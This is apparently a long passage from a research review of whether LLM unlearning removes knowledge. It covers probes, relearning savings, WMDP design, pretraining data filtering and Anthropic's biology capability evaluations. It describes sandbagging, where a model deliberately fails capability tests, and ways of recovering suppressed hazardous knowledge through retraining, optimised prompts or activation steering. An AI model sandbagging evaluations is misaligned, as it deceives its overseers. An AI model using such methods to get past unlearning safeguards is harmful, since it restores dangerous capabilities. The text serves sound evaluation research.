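|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0 | 0.857 |
| IDK | 1.05 | 79.4 | 0.929 |

Probe accuracy barely changed, even when a method had almost destroyed the model. But this evidence is weaker than it appears. The accuracies match 13 and 12 correct out of 14, the total that seven passages and their controls would give. Rupa and Andy also count a probe that is always wrong as always right, since its labels could be reversed. This avoids mistaking a reversed signal for an absent one, but with seven passages it raises the average score of an uninformative probe to 0.66. When they shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, the score reached 0.929 in about one case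 in 20. For a single layer, the score reached that often would be lower.

Some of the signature does not come from memory. An untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights produced an average difference of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. By the last layer, the random network's signal had disappeared while the trained model's was still clear, so the readings there are better evidence of memorisation. The RMU result does not test forgetting, because the model could still recite the passages almost as well as before.

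Rupa and Andy made a more convincing comparison with a much smaller network. They trained it to memorise nine secrets, then to imitate another network that had never learned them. It stopped producing the secrets, and its predictions on other text were almost as good as before. The probe still scored 0.92 on it, but at most 0.66 on the network it imitated. This difference is evidence that a trace of the original training survived.

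A model does not rely on that trace to recite the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, the signature at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The model still recited the passages, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.12 nats per token. A signature that survives unlearning therefore does not show that the model could still produce the passage.

### What a linear probe can miss

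A probe can also fail to find information that is there. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input was 16 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, which the network compressed into four. The researchers therefore knew exactly what the network should contain. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, here called B, while still reconstructing the other 15.

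When they froze the part of the network that compresses the input, the output for B barely indicated whether B was present, with an AUC of 0.505. Restoring a single constant, whose altered value had kept the output below its activation threshold, raised the AUC to 0.815. With false alarms held to about 1 per cent, the restored output still detected B in only 35.5 per cent of the cases where it was present.

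Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that made the output larger but not more accurate. The repaired output was larger for inputs that lacked B than for inputs that contained it. An evaluator who tested only inputs containing B could have mistaken the increase for recovery, just as a high hit rate can be misleading without the false-alarm rate.

The results changed when the compressing part was also trained. Restoring the constant no longer helped, and the AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.87 to 0.51. A more flexible probe made of decision trees still detected B, though its AUC fell from 0.93 before suppression to 0.72. Adding a small amount of random noise to the activations reduced this probe to chance as well.

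B's trace shrank almost as much when the researchers trained the network only on the other 15 outputs, with no training against B, because the trace had been interfering with the reconstruction of those outputs. The retain loss in an unlearning method might have a similar effect. Samanta and colleagues say that their experiment does not establish whether language models behave this way, but it does show that a linear probe scoring at chance does not prove deletion.

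### Do these studies disagree?

Dingeto's readout and the memorisation signature measure different things, so one can disappear while the other survives. The readout has to pick the correct answer to a question from several options. The signature distinguishes a whole passage that the model has memorised from one it has not, without identifying any fact in it. Dingeto also tested scientific questions in models with at least 7 billion parameters, while Rupa and Andy applied the four methods to licences and similar text in a far smaller model.

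*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conflicts with Dingeto more directly, because it also concerns answers to questions, including those in WMDP. The researchers trained a decoder at each layer to write out the forgotten answers from the activations. They conclude that current methods mainly make the model's output insensitive to knowledge that is still in its hidden layers. Such a decoder can find information that a single direction misses, but it can also learn likely answers from its own training. Running it on a model that had never learned the facts would show how often it can produce the answers without help from the model. Probes can also fail on models trained to defeat them.

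Kaleem's experiment helps explain how both conclusions could be partly right. Kaleem also applied NPO to every layer of a small Qwen 3 model, and RMU to the MLPs in three of its blocks. Linear probes then identified the forgotten birth cities 10 to 17 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent for the reference model, which agrees with Dingeto's result. The probes had detected the facts in the earlier frozen-layer models, so the low scores were not just due to weak probes. Yet the unlearned models relearned the facts faster than the reference model learned them, so something from the original training probably remained in a form, or in layers, that the probes did not read.

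## Does faster relearning prove that knowledge remained?

A relearning test can detect something that other probes miss, as it did in Kaleem's experiment. But the test also gives the model the answers, so an evaluator has to distinguish what the model kept from what it learned during the test.

### Savings in human memory

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), describes tests in which he was the only participant. He memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables, eight lists at a time, until he could recite each one twice without a mistake. After an interval of between 19 minutes and 31 days, he learned the same lists again to the same standard. He measured what he had retained by the time he saved:

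savings (%) = 100 × (L − R) / (L − 85)

L is the number of seconds the first learning took, and R is the number relearning took. Ebbinghaus subtracted 85 seconds from L because he spent about that long on the recitations. If the first learning took 1,085 seconds and relearning took 748, the saving is 337 seconds out of 1,000, or 33.7 per cent. His average saving after one day was 33.7 per cent. He saved 58 per cent after 19 minutes and about a fifth after a month.

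The measure works even if the person cannot recall any of the list or remember having learned it, but it does not show what they retained. Ebbinghaus might have relearned a list faster because he remembered the order of the syllables, or only because the syllables had become familiar.

### Relearning what people fail to recognise

The psychologist Thomas Nelson published a design in 1971 that separates the two. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, describe how it works:

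1. People learn pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR.
2. Weeks later, they see each number and try to recall the noun.
3. The experimenter takes the pairs they missed, keeps some as they were and swaps the nouns in others, to make 44–CHAIR and 96–BOOK.
4. People study the whole list once more and take another test.

The numbers and nouns are equally familiar in the unchanged and swapped pairs, so if people do better on the unchanged pairs, they must have retained something about which noun went with which number. Memory of the old pairs could also make the swapped pairs harder to learn. This would exaggerate the savings, but it would still be evidence that some memory remained.

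In 1978 Nelson reported savings even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised. Groninger and Groninger suspected that his procedure favoured relearning, because people had first learned the pairs for a recall test and he also measured savings by recall. In their experiment, 35 students learned 20 number-noun pairs until they could pick each noun from five options. Two to four weeks later, the students tried to recall the nouns and then to match all the numbers with the nouns. They then studied a new list once, for five seconds per pair, and had eight seconds to recall each noun.

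| Result before relearning | Unchanged pairs recalled (%) | Swapped pairs recalled (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recalled nor recognised | 38.3 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| Recognised but not recalled | 60.0 | 27.3 | 32.7 |

The top row covers about 250 pairs of each kind, and the bottom row covers only 40 unchanged and 44 swapped pairs. When the students had unlimited time to answer, the difference in the top row shrank to seven points and was only just significant.

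These results do not require a special kind of memory that only relearning can detect. In signal detection terms, a student who matches 44 with the wrong noun may still have some evidence for BOOK, but more for the noun they chose. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, suggest that relearning adds to whatever is already in memory. If recall requires a strength of 5, a forgotten pair with a strength of 3 needs only 2 more, while a new pair needs all 5. They caution that test scores may not add up this simply.

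Groninger and Groninger offer another explanation. Someone who originally learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849 might not think of it when shown 49 alone, or even in a recognition test. Studying the pair again could bring the gold rush back to mind. The person would then have kept a way of learning the pair as well as a weak memory of it.

Later experiments support Nelson's finding. In *The Six R's of Remembering* (2013), MacLeod reports that he confirmed it with words and pictures in 1988, but found savings only when people took a recall test after relearning. Groninger and Groninger had found savings on a recognition test too. In an earlier experiment, MacLeod had people learn pairs such as 27–*maison*. When people had forgotten a pair, they learned its translation, 27–house, as well as they relearned unchanged pairs. At least some of the savings therefore came from memory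 of the meaning rather than the particular word.

### A similar experiment with a language model

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the same reasoning to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium, and trained copies of the model on different sentences about them. This gave each fact one of three histories:

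| History | Example sentences about the invented world |
|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |
| Parts only | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. Dalooq's element is zoridium. |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium. Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. |

The parts-only history serves the same purpose as Nelson's swapped pairs. It includes both Myrorak and zoridium but never pairs them. The wrong-answer history tests whether practice at naming Myrorak's element would make any answer easier to learn. Zhou rotated the histories between copies, so easy facts could not favour one history.

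Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained each copy on two sentences stating the correct fact. The questions that measured learning were worded differently from those sentences.

Zhou scored answers by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer among eight candidates. The gain is the rise in log-odds since the start of relearning, averaged over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 weight updates. Savings are the gain for taught facts minus the gain for parts-only facts.

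Zhou used 384 facts to set up the procedure and kept the other 192 for the final test. In that test, savings averaged 0.177 nats. The three training runs gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and their confidence intervals all excluded zero. An average of 0.177 nats means that relearning multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large for taught facts as for parts-only ones. Most of the advantage came in the first few updates, and it had almost disappeared by the sixteenth.

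Zhou also converted the savings into updates. Taught facts reached a probability of 0.9 about 0.69 of an update sooner than parts-only facts. Entirely new facts typically needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates, so the saving was about 18 per cent of that number. This figure is less certain than the savings in log-odds because it relies on interpolation between measurements, the new facts were not matched to the others, and the interval for one of the three runs included zero.

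### What explains the savings?

Practice at answering the question does not seem to explain the result. In a second experiment with all three histories, facts with a wrong answer gained no more than parts-only facts (the average difference was −0.002 nats), while taught facts again gained about 0.17 nats more than either. But Zhou acknowledges that the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and hidden a benefit from practice. The savings over parts-only facts were less consistent this time, and the confidence interval was above zero in only two of the three runs.

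The taught facts also had a head start. After 100 steps, the log-odds of their answers were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher than those of parts-only facts, a larger difference than the savings. Zhou measured each gain from the fact's own starting point and estimated what the savings would be with no head start. The estimates remained positive in every run, although they may depend on extrapolation.

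Zhou tried to remove the head start by making the model forget more. One procedure reduced it to 0.09 nats, but only by damaging the model so badly that it could no longer predict ordinary text from the stream. The result therefore concerns partly forgotten facts, which an output test could still have detected, unlike the pairs that Nelson's participants failed to recognise.

Zhou originally planned to measure savings at a point where the models' answers were practically equivalent, defined as a distance of at most 0.03 between their answer distributions. Zhou later found that even models with the same history were 0.040 apart when they differed only in the random seed used for training, so no pair could realistically have passed. Anyone who compares an unlearned model with a single never-trained reference faces the same problem.

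Savings also do not measure how much of a fact remains. Before the stream of new facts began, savings were −4.89 nats because the taught answers were already so probable that they had little room to improve. Between steps 50 and 250, savings stayed at about 0.18 to 0.21 nats while the head start shrank and then grew again, so a model's answers did not predict how much it would benefit from relearning.

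The experiment used one small model and ordinary continued training instead of unlearning. Unlearning can push an answer's probability far below that of an answer the model never learned, as it did in Kaleem's frozen-layer models. The suppressed answer might then need more updates than a new one to reach a probability of 0.9, even if the model still had the fact. In that case, slow relearning would be weak evidence that unlearning had removed the fact.

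### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Zhou compared the speed of learning because the retraining supplied every answer. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger instead retrained unlearned models on some of the facts in the forget set and tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first group. On these held-out facts, the models recovered most of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

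The test works only if the two groups of facts are independent. If a model relearns that an invented author was born in Karachi and then gives her nationality as Pakistani, it may have inferred the nationality from the birthplace. When birthdays are assigned at random to invented people, one person's birthday provides no information about another's. A model that starts giving the right dates for people left out of the retraining must have got them from somewhere else, most likely its earlier training.

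Questions about independent facts can still share patterns that a model can learn. If the correct option is usually the longest, retraining on half the questions can teach a model to choose the longest option in the other half. Similar wording can also help a model answer, as it did when an unlearned TOFU model regained authors' names after training on questions about other authors.

### Can the test teach the answer?

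Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests put new information into a model and then treat it as knowledge the model had kept. One of their experiments used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had never seen its 200 invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author. Fine-tuning the model on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions significantly raised its accuracy on others.

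If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, an evaluator might have interpreted the rise as recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations in TOFU. Part of the rise may also come from practice with multiple-choice questions or, if some authors appeared in both sets, from clues in other questions about the same author. Any of these would mislead an evaluator without a reference model.

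Their second example is an optimised prompt, a string of tokens that a computer search has chosen to make an unlearned model answer correctly. In an earlier study, such a prompt had raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to specify that many correct answers with the information that the prompt could carry:

- answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits
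- prompt: 100 tokens × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Each question has four options, so an answer takes 2 bits, and each token is one of about 32,000. The prompt is therefore long enough to contain the answers. (It would need even fewer bits in practice, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right.)

This calculation shows only how much the prompt could hold. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers. The original model guided the search, which might have let some information through, but a leak of more than a thousand answers from so few examples seems unlikely.

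Feng and colleagues also tested the idea directly by training a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them. They then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a prompt. Adding the prompt to the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that the prompt injected knowledge. But the ordinary model already knew some biology, and the prompt may have helped it use that knowledge or handle the question format. Optimising a prompt on the ordinary model itself would help separate these explanations.

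### Recovery that depends on the scoring

The apparent recovery of knowledge also depended on how Feng and colleagues scored the answers. With an optimised prompt, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 53.9 per cent when they scored the letter the model preferred, but 26.3 per cent when the model had to write the answer. Retraining also largely restored accuracy by letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly in models unlearned with NPO. Retraining needed fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning, so a failed attempt at recovery may only mean that the evaluator chose a different format.

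Feng and colleagues propose two principles for better tests. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. They recommend that evaluators set and disclose a limit on how much information a test may add and report results for several answer formats.

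They also suggest looking for text that a model produces from a much shorter prompt. If a 10-token prompt makes a model reproduce a 40-token passage, the prompt is unlikely to contain the whole passage, so the model must supply much of it. Finding such a prompt is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text, but failing to find one is inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular passage.

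The injection objection is strongest against tests that report only how much an unlearned model's score rises. Nelson and Zhou gave people or models the same training on items they had learned before and items they had not. The training supplied new information about both kinds of item, so that information alone cannot explain why one kind improved faster. Evaluators can make the same comparison by retraining an unlearned model and a reference model that was never trained on the removed knowledge, using identical data. They still have to check whether unlearning caused general damage, because retraining may repair that damage and raise the unlearned model's score more than the reference's.

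### Right answers with the wrong reasons

A study posted on an AI-safety forum took six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had unlearned biosecurity material and retrained them on school arithmetic problems, to avoid teaching them the answers. The original model answered 73.2 per cent of the biosecurity questions in WMDP correctly.

| Unlearning method | Biosecurity questions, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) |
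|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| Variant of RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| Variant of NPO | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK+AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

Arithmetic problems contain no biology, so they could not have taught the models these answers. The increase for RMU is hard to explain unless much of the knowledge was still in the weights. For gradient difference, the general MMLU score rose more than the biosecurity score, which suggests the training repaired a badly damaged model. The repaired model may have answered with biology that a model trained without the forget set would also know. The two NPO models still wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores reflect a changed preference among answer letters more than an ability to answer the questions.

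The author also read what some models wrote when an answer changed. Most of these models had not been retrained but had a direction removed from their activations. The written reasoning supported only 40 per cent of the recovered answers in the RMU model and 47 per cent in its variant. In the rest, the text either contradicted the chosen answer or did not support it. The author found a similar pattern in a smaller check after the arithmetic training, though in that check the author knew which answers had changed.

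The two models sometimes reasoned badly even before the intervention. On questions they had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer only 63 and 60 per cent of the time. For recovered answers, the rate was 13 to 23 percentage points lower, a much smaller gap than a comparison with perfect reasoning would suggest.

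## What does this mean for tests of dangerous knowledge?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by supplying knowledge needed for a biological or chemical weapon. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. To argue that a model is safe because it lacks the knowledge, they have to show that even a determined user couldn't get it from the model, but a low score shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test.

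### Four reasons for the same low score

Suppose four models each answer 25 of 100 four-option questions correctly, which is the score expected from guessing. The first never learned the material. The second learned it, but unlearning suppressed it. The third knows the material but refuses 60 of the questions and gets 25 of the other 40 right. The fourth knows every answer and deliberately gets 75 wrong, which is known as sandbagging.

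| Explanation | Is the knowledge in the model? | What could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Little or none of it | Teaching the model the material, or putting it in the prompt |
| Suppression | At least some of it | New wordings, or further training, even on unrelated text |
| Refusal | Yes | Testing a version of the model without safeguards |
| Sandbagging | Yes | Removing the model's reason to hide the answers |

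Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to rule out the last three explanations. They may give the model worked examples, time to reason, tools or extra training. The better they do this, the more strongly a low score suggests that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability, and models without it always fail the test. If poor elicitation makes half of the capable models fail too, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50 to 67 per cent. If good elicitation lets 95 per cent of capable models pass, a failure raises it to 95 per cent.

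Sandbagging is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because a model that fails deliberately can also do so when given extra help. A model that guesses will get 15 or fewer of 100 four-option questions right only about 1 per cent of the time, so a score well below 15 suggests that the model can identify the right answers, unless training has taught it particular wrong answers. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored about 25, although a readout of its activations like Dingeto's might still detect that it recognises the right answers.

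Direct evidence on sandbagging is limited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes pre-release tests of both models, reports that monitoring found no sandbagging. The company also found weak evidence that this model may be harder to monitor than earlier ones, so the lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

### How experts built WMDP

People could learn dangerous information from a public test of weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore wrote WMDP's questions about knowledge that is close to the most dangerous material but not part of it. Some questions concern a precursor (earlier work that leads to the dangerous knowledge), some a neighbour (a similar but less sensitive topic) and some a component. Similarly, a test of wedding-cake making that avoided mentioning wedding cakes might include questions about baking a plain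 sponge (a precursor), decorating a large birthday cake (a neighbour) and making icing (a component).

Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions that such an attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Li and colleagues dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls. The work cost more than $200,000. (Versions of the benchmark differ in size. One version of the paper counts 1,520 biology questions, while a widely used set has 1,273.)

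The reviews removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Two models, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This comparison suggests only that the public questions can stand in for the private ones that were removed. It does not establish that either set predicts what a person could do with the model's help. The comparison covers two models and one unlearning method, and a score near 30 per cent on 122 questions has a standard error of about four points. The same writers also wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so any clues that helped models guess the public answers could have helped with the private ones.

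### What a WMDP score means

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be safe if it cannot combine separate facts into a long sequence of steps.

The claim about low scores is doubtful for unlearned models. The arithmetic experiment showed that retraining without any biology can restore most of an RMU model's biosecurity score. Li and colleagues also found that further training restored cybersecurity knowledge in an unlearned Mistral model. They intend their method for models available only through a company's servers, and say that it does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public.

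Li and colleagues also note that multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks. The questions cannot distinguish a model that understands a concept from one that has memorised a sentence about it. This is a particular concern in biology, because many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. The questions also do not test whether a model would give an attacker the information in a useful form when it was needed. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, and suggest treating a high score as a reason for closer testing, such as trials by biosecurity experts.

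### Training models without the material

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, comes close to providing a never-trained reference for WMDP. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered sensitive biology:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from research papers on the sensitive topics, producing a list of 6,178 terms.
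2. A simple text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.
3. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage.
4. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those it judged to be about the sensitive topics, or 5 per cent of the total.

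Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

On labelled test documents, the term list caught 98 per cent of the targeted documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering may therefore have left a little of the targeted material in the models' training data, and it also removed a good deal of ordinary biology.

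The WMDP questions also contain clues to the right answers. Always choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46 per cent of the time. When three other language models saw the options without the questions, they scored between 50 and 55 per cent. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, whereas three independent guessers would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed these 405 questions and call the remaining 868 the robust set.

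One of the three models had a knowledge cutoff before WMDP was released, so it could not have memorised the questions. But it might still have used biological knowledge. If only one option is a true statement, a model that knows the subject can pick it without seeing the question.

A second version of the test uses cloze items, in which the answer with the highest length-adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. The researchers excluded 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above", leaving 1,076 questions.

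The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would yield 25 per cent in every column.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the scores on the robust questions are 43.0, 35.4 and 34.0.) Two other combinations of the filters gave similar results, with 35.3 and 36.8 per cent on the robust questions and 25.7 and 25.2 per cent on the cloze items. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, where the unfiltered model scored 44.9 per cent, the strongly filtered model 43.2 and the weakly filtered model 44.8.

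The researchers take the large difference between the shortcut and robust questions as confirmation that models exploit patterns in the benchmark. But filtering lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points, and on the robust questions by only about nine. If the shortcuts depended only on cues like option length, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to the shortcut scores. Picking an answer without seeing the question probably draws partly on knowledge of biology, so the robust set may exclude some questions that measure that knowledge.

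### What ignorance looks like in the scores

On the cloze items, the filtered models did no better than guessing, given a standard error of about 1.3 points. On the robust questions, they scored nine or ten points above chance, which is too much to be luck. An evaluator who compared that multiple-choice score with chance might conclude that dangerous knowledge remained, although the models had seen almost none of the material. The models may have scored above chance by using general biology, clues left in the options, or knowledge from the few documents that the filter missed.

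The unlearned Zephyr model scored 31.2 per cent on the full set of biology questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, even models trained on very little material about the subject scored about 40 per cent. Zephyr is a different model with different training, so the scores are not directly comparable, but ignorance of the sensitive material alone evidently does not lower a score to near 25 per cent. An unlearned model that scores so low may have lost the ability to use ordinary biology or clues in the options.

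The researchers also treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that makes activations on hazardous text unlike the original ones. Circuit breaking gave lower multiple-choice scores than filtering but slightly higher cloze scores, so which safeguard seemed better depended on the test format.

The filtered models might have scored poorly because the filter had also removed biology exams, leaving them less familiar with such questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other sources, again removing any that the term list flagged. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6 to 45.6 per cent and the weakly filtered one from 33.9 to 35.8. The gap remained about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

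### Retraining the filtered models

The researchers then tried to teach the models the knowledge by training each one twice through about 24,000 papers on the sensitive topics, a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The papers included the ones experts had used to write the WMDP questions, so the training could have raised the scores.

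A second experiment better distinguishes ignorance from suppression. The researchers repeated the training with Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, while the protection in the models with circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Both kinds of model started with low scores, but general articles restored the knowledge only in those that had learned it earlier.

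One attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but did not work for cloze items. It altered the models' activations in a way optimised on 32 other questions, and the researchers suspect that it helped the models use general tricks for choosing among options. A failed experiment supports this idea. The researchers added papers to the training data that had been rewritten to contain false biology, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. Unless some correct facts survived the rewriting, the models had become better at the test without learning the answers.

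The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more. They argue that good training text may be harder to get, and cite the $200,000 cost of WMDP. But Li and colleagues give that figure for the benchmark questions, and the papers used for retraining had already been published, so it is weak evidence of what the text would cost. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped when the unfiltered one passed 50 per cent on the biology questions, so the results may not hold for much more capable models.

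### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it when someone provides it. For another test in *Deep Ignorance*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

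A closed-book test measures only the knowledge stored in a model's weights, so it can underestimate what a user could get from the same model with a search tool. The user could run the same search without the model, so the model may add little. However, it might explain a paper that the user could find but not understand.

Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering also lowered scores when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers. But no model resisted an attacker who first retrained it and then supplied the abstract.

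### How developers now test for this knowledge

Few developers would rely on WMDP alone to judge a current model. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company used several test formats, which support different conclusions.

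| Format | What the test involved | Result | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Virology questions with images | 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22 | Specialist knowledge |
| Long tasks | Two multi-step virology tasks, scored automatically | 0.81 and 0.87, where above 0.80 counts as notable | Ability to connect the steps on paper |
| Expert grading | Specialists worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 in biology, and no rating of 4 | How useful specialists find it |
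| Exercise with people | Five teams had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an invented disease | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' | What people can produce with the model's help |

The first and third rows show how much results can differ between two test formats. The model scored more than twice as high as the average expert on the virology questions, but the biologists who worked with it typically rated it as saving an expert time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist.

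Expert ratings are also limited because they come from very few people. Two of the three chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0, meaning its help was no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

In the crop exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have finished the task without the model. The system card describes no group that worked without it, so this is the participants' opinion rather than a measured effect. An uplift trial measures the effect by giving the same task to people with and without the model. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes two such trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Uplift trials give the most direct evidence of what a model adds, but a small difference between the groups could still mean that the participants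 did not know how to use the model well.

Automated scores also need to be checked against real-world results. Anthropic plans to retire one test of biological design because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Small score differences between models may mean little too. Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the updated version of the virology test but lower on the old one.

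### Refusals and conservative decisions

Refusals lowered some of the scores, so Anthropic ran several of the tests on an earlier version of the model that it had trained without safeguards. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

A refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Mythos could therefore answer a biology question that Fable blocks, even though both have learned the same things.

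Anthropic finds it difficult to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it assumes that the model has and applies the corresponding protections. It made the same assumption for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A test that underestimates the model then does less harm, because the case for releasing it rests on the safeguards rather than on the model's ignorance.

For new weapons, the company does argue that Mythos 5.1 falls short, so elicitation matters more there. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but criticises the evidence, noting that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts and that no independent body had checked the result.

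The review also questions a test in which the model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens to design RNA sequences. The reviewers estimate that human participants had between two and ten times the resources, based partly on token prices and specialists' wages. Price is a crude way to compare a model's effort with a person's. More usefully, they recommend that Anthropic raise the token limit and report whether the score rises. If it did, the published score would be an underestimate of the model's ability.

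### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

Recognition tests can overstate what a user could obtain from a model, because a user does not have a list of four options that is sure to contain the right answer. Even a model with excellent scores may give poor advice when it has to write a plan. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 was too optimistic at first, made large numerical errors and presented guesses as figures. It readily corrected its plans when someone challenged them, but the people who most needed its help lacked the expertise to notice the mistakes and tended to carry them forward.

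A model that recognizes a dangerous fact but fails to produce it may still pose a risk, for two reasons. First, some users already have a list of candidate answers from papers or web searches and only need help identifying the right one. Second, the failure can be temporary. In the recall experiments, models that failed to state a fact when asked directly could often do so after reasoning before answering or being given a single token of the answer.

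Open questions, by contrast, can understate what a model knows. The model may refuse, or unlearning may have affected only the wording that the evaluator used. Results also depend on the evaluator's skill. Anthropic's own science fellows found when testing Mythos 5.1 that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information, so less knowledgeable testers might have underestimated the model.

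How serious each error is depends on who will have the weights. A company that keeps them can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the tests turn out to be wrong. Once the weights are public, the company can't take back the copies or stop others from retraining them. Underestimating the model's knowledge is then much more serious, and the knowledge left in the weights matters more than what the model outputs when prompted.

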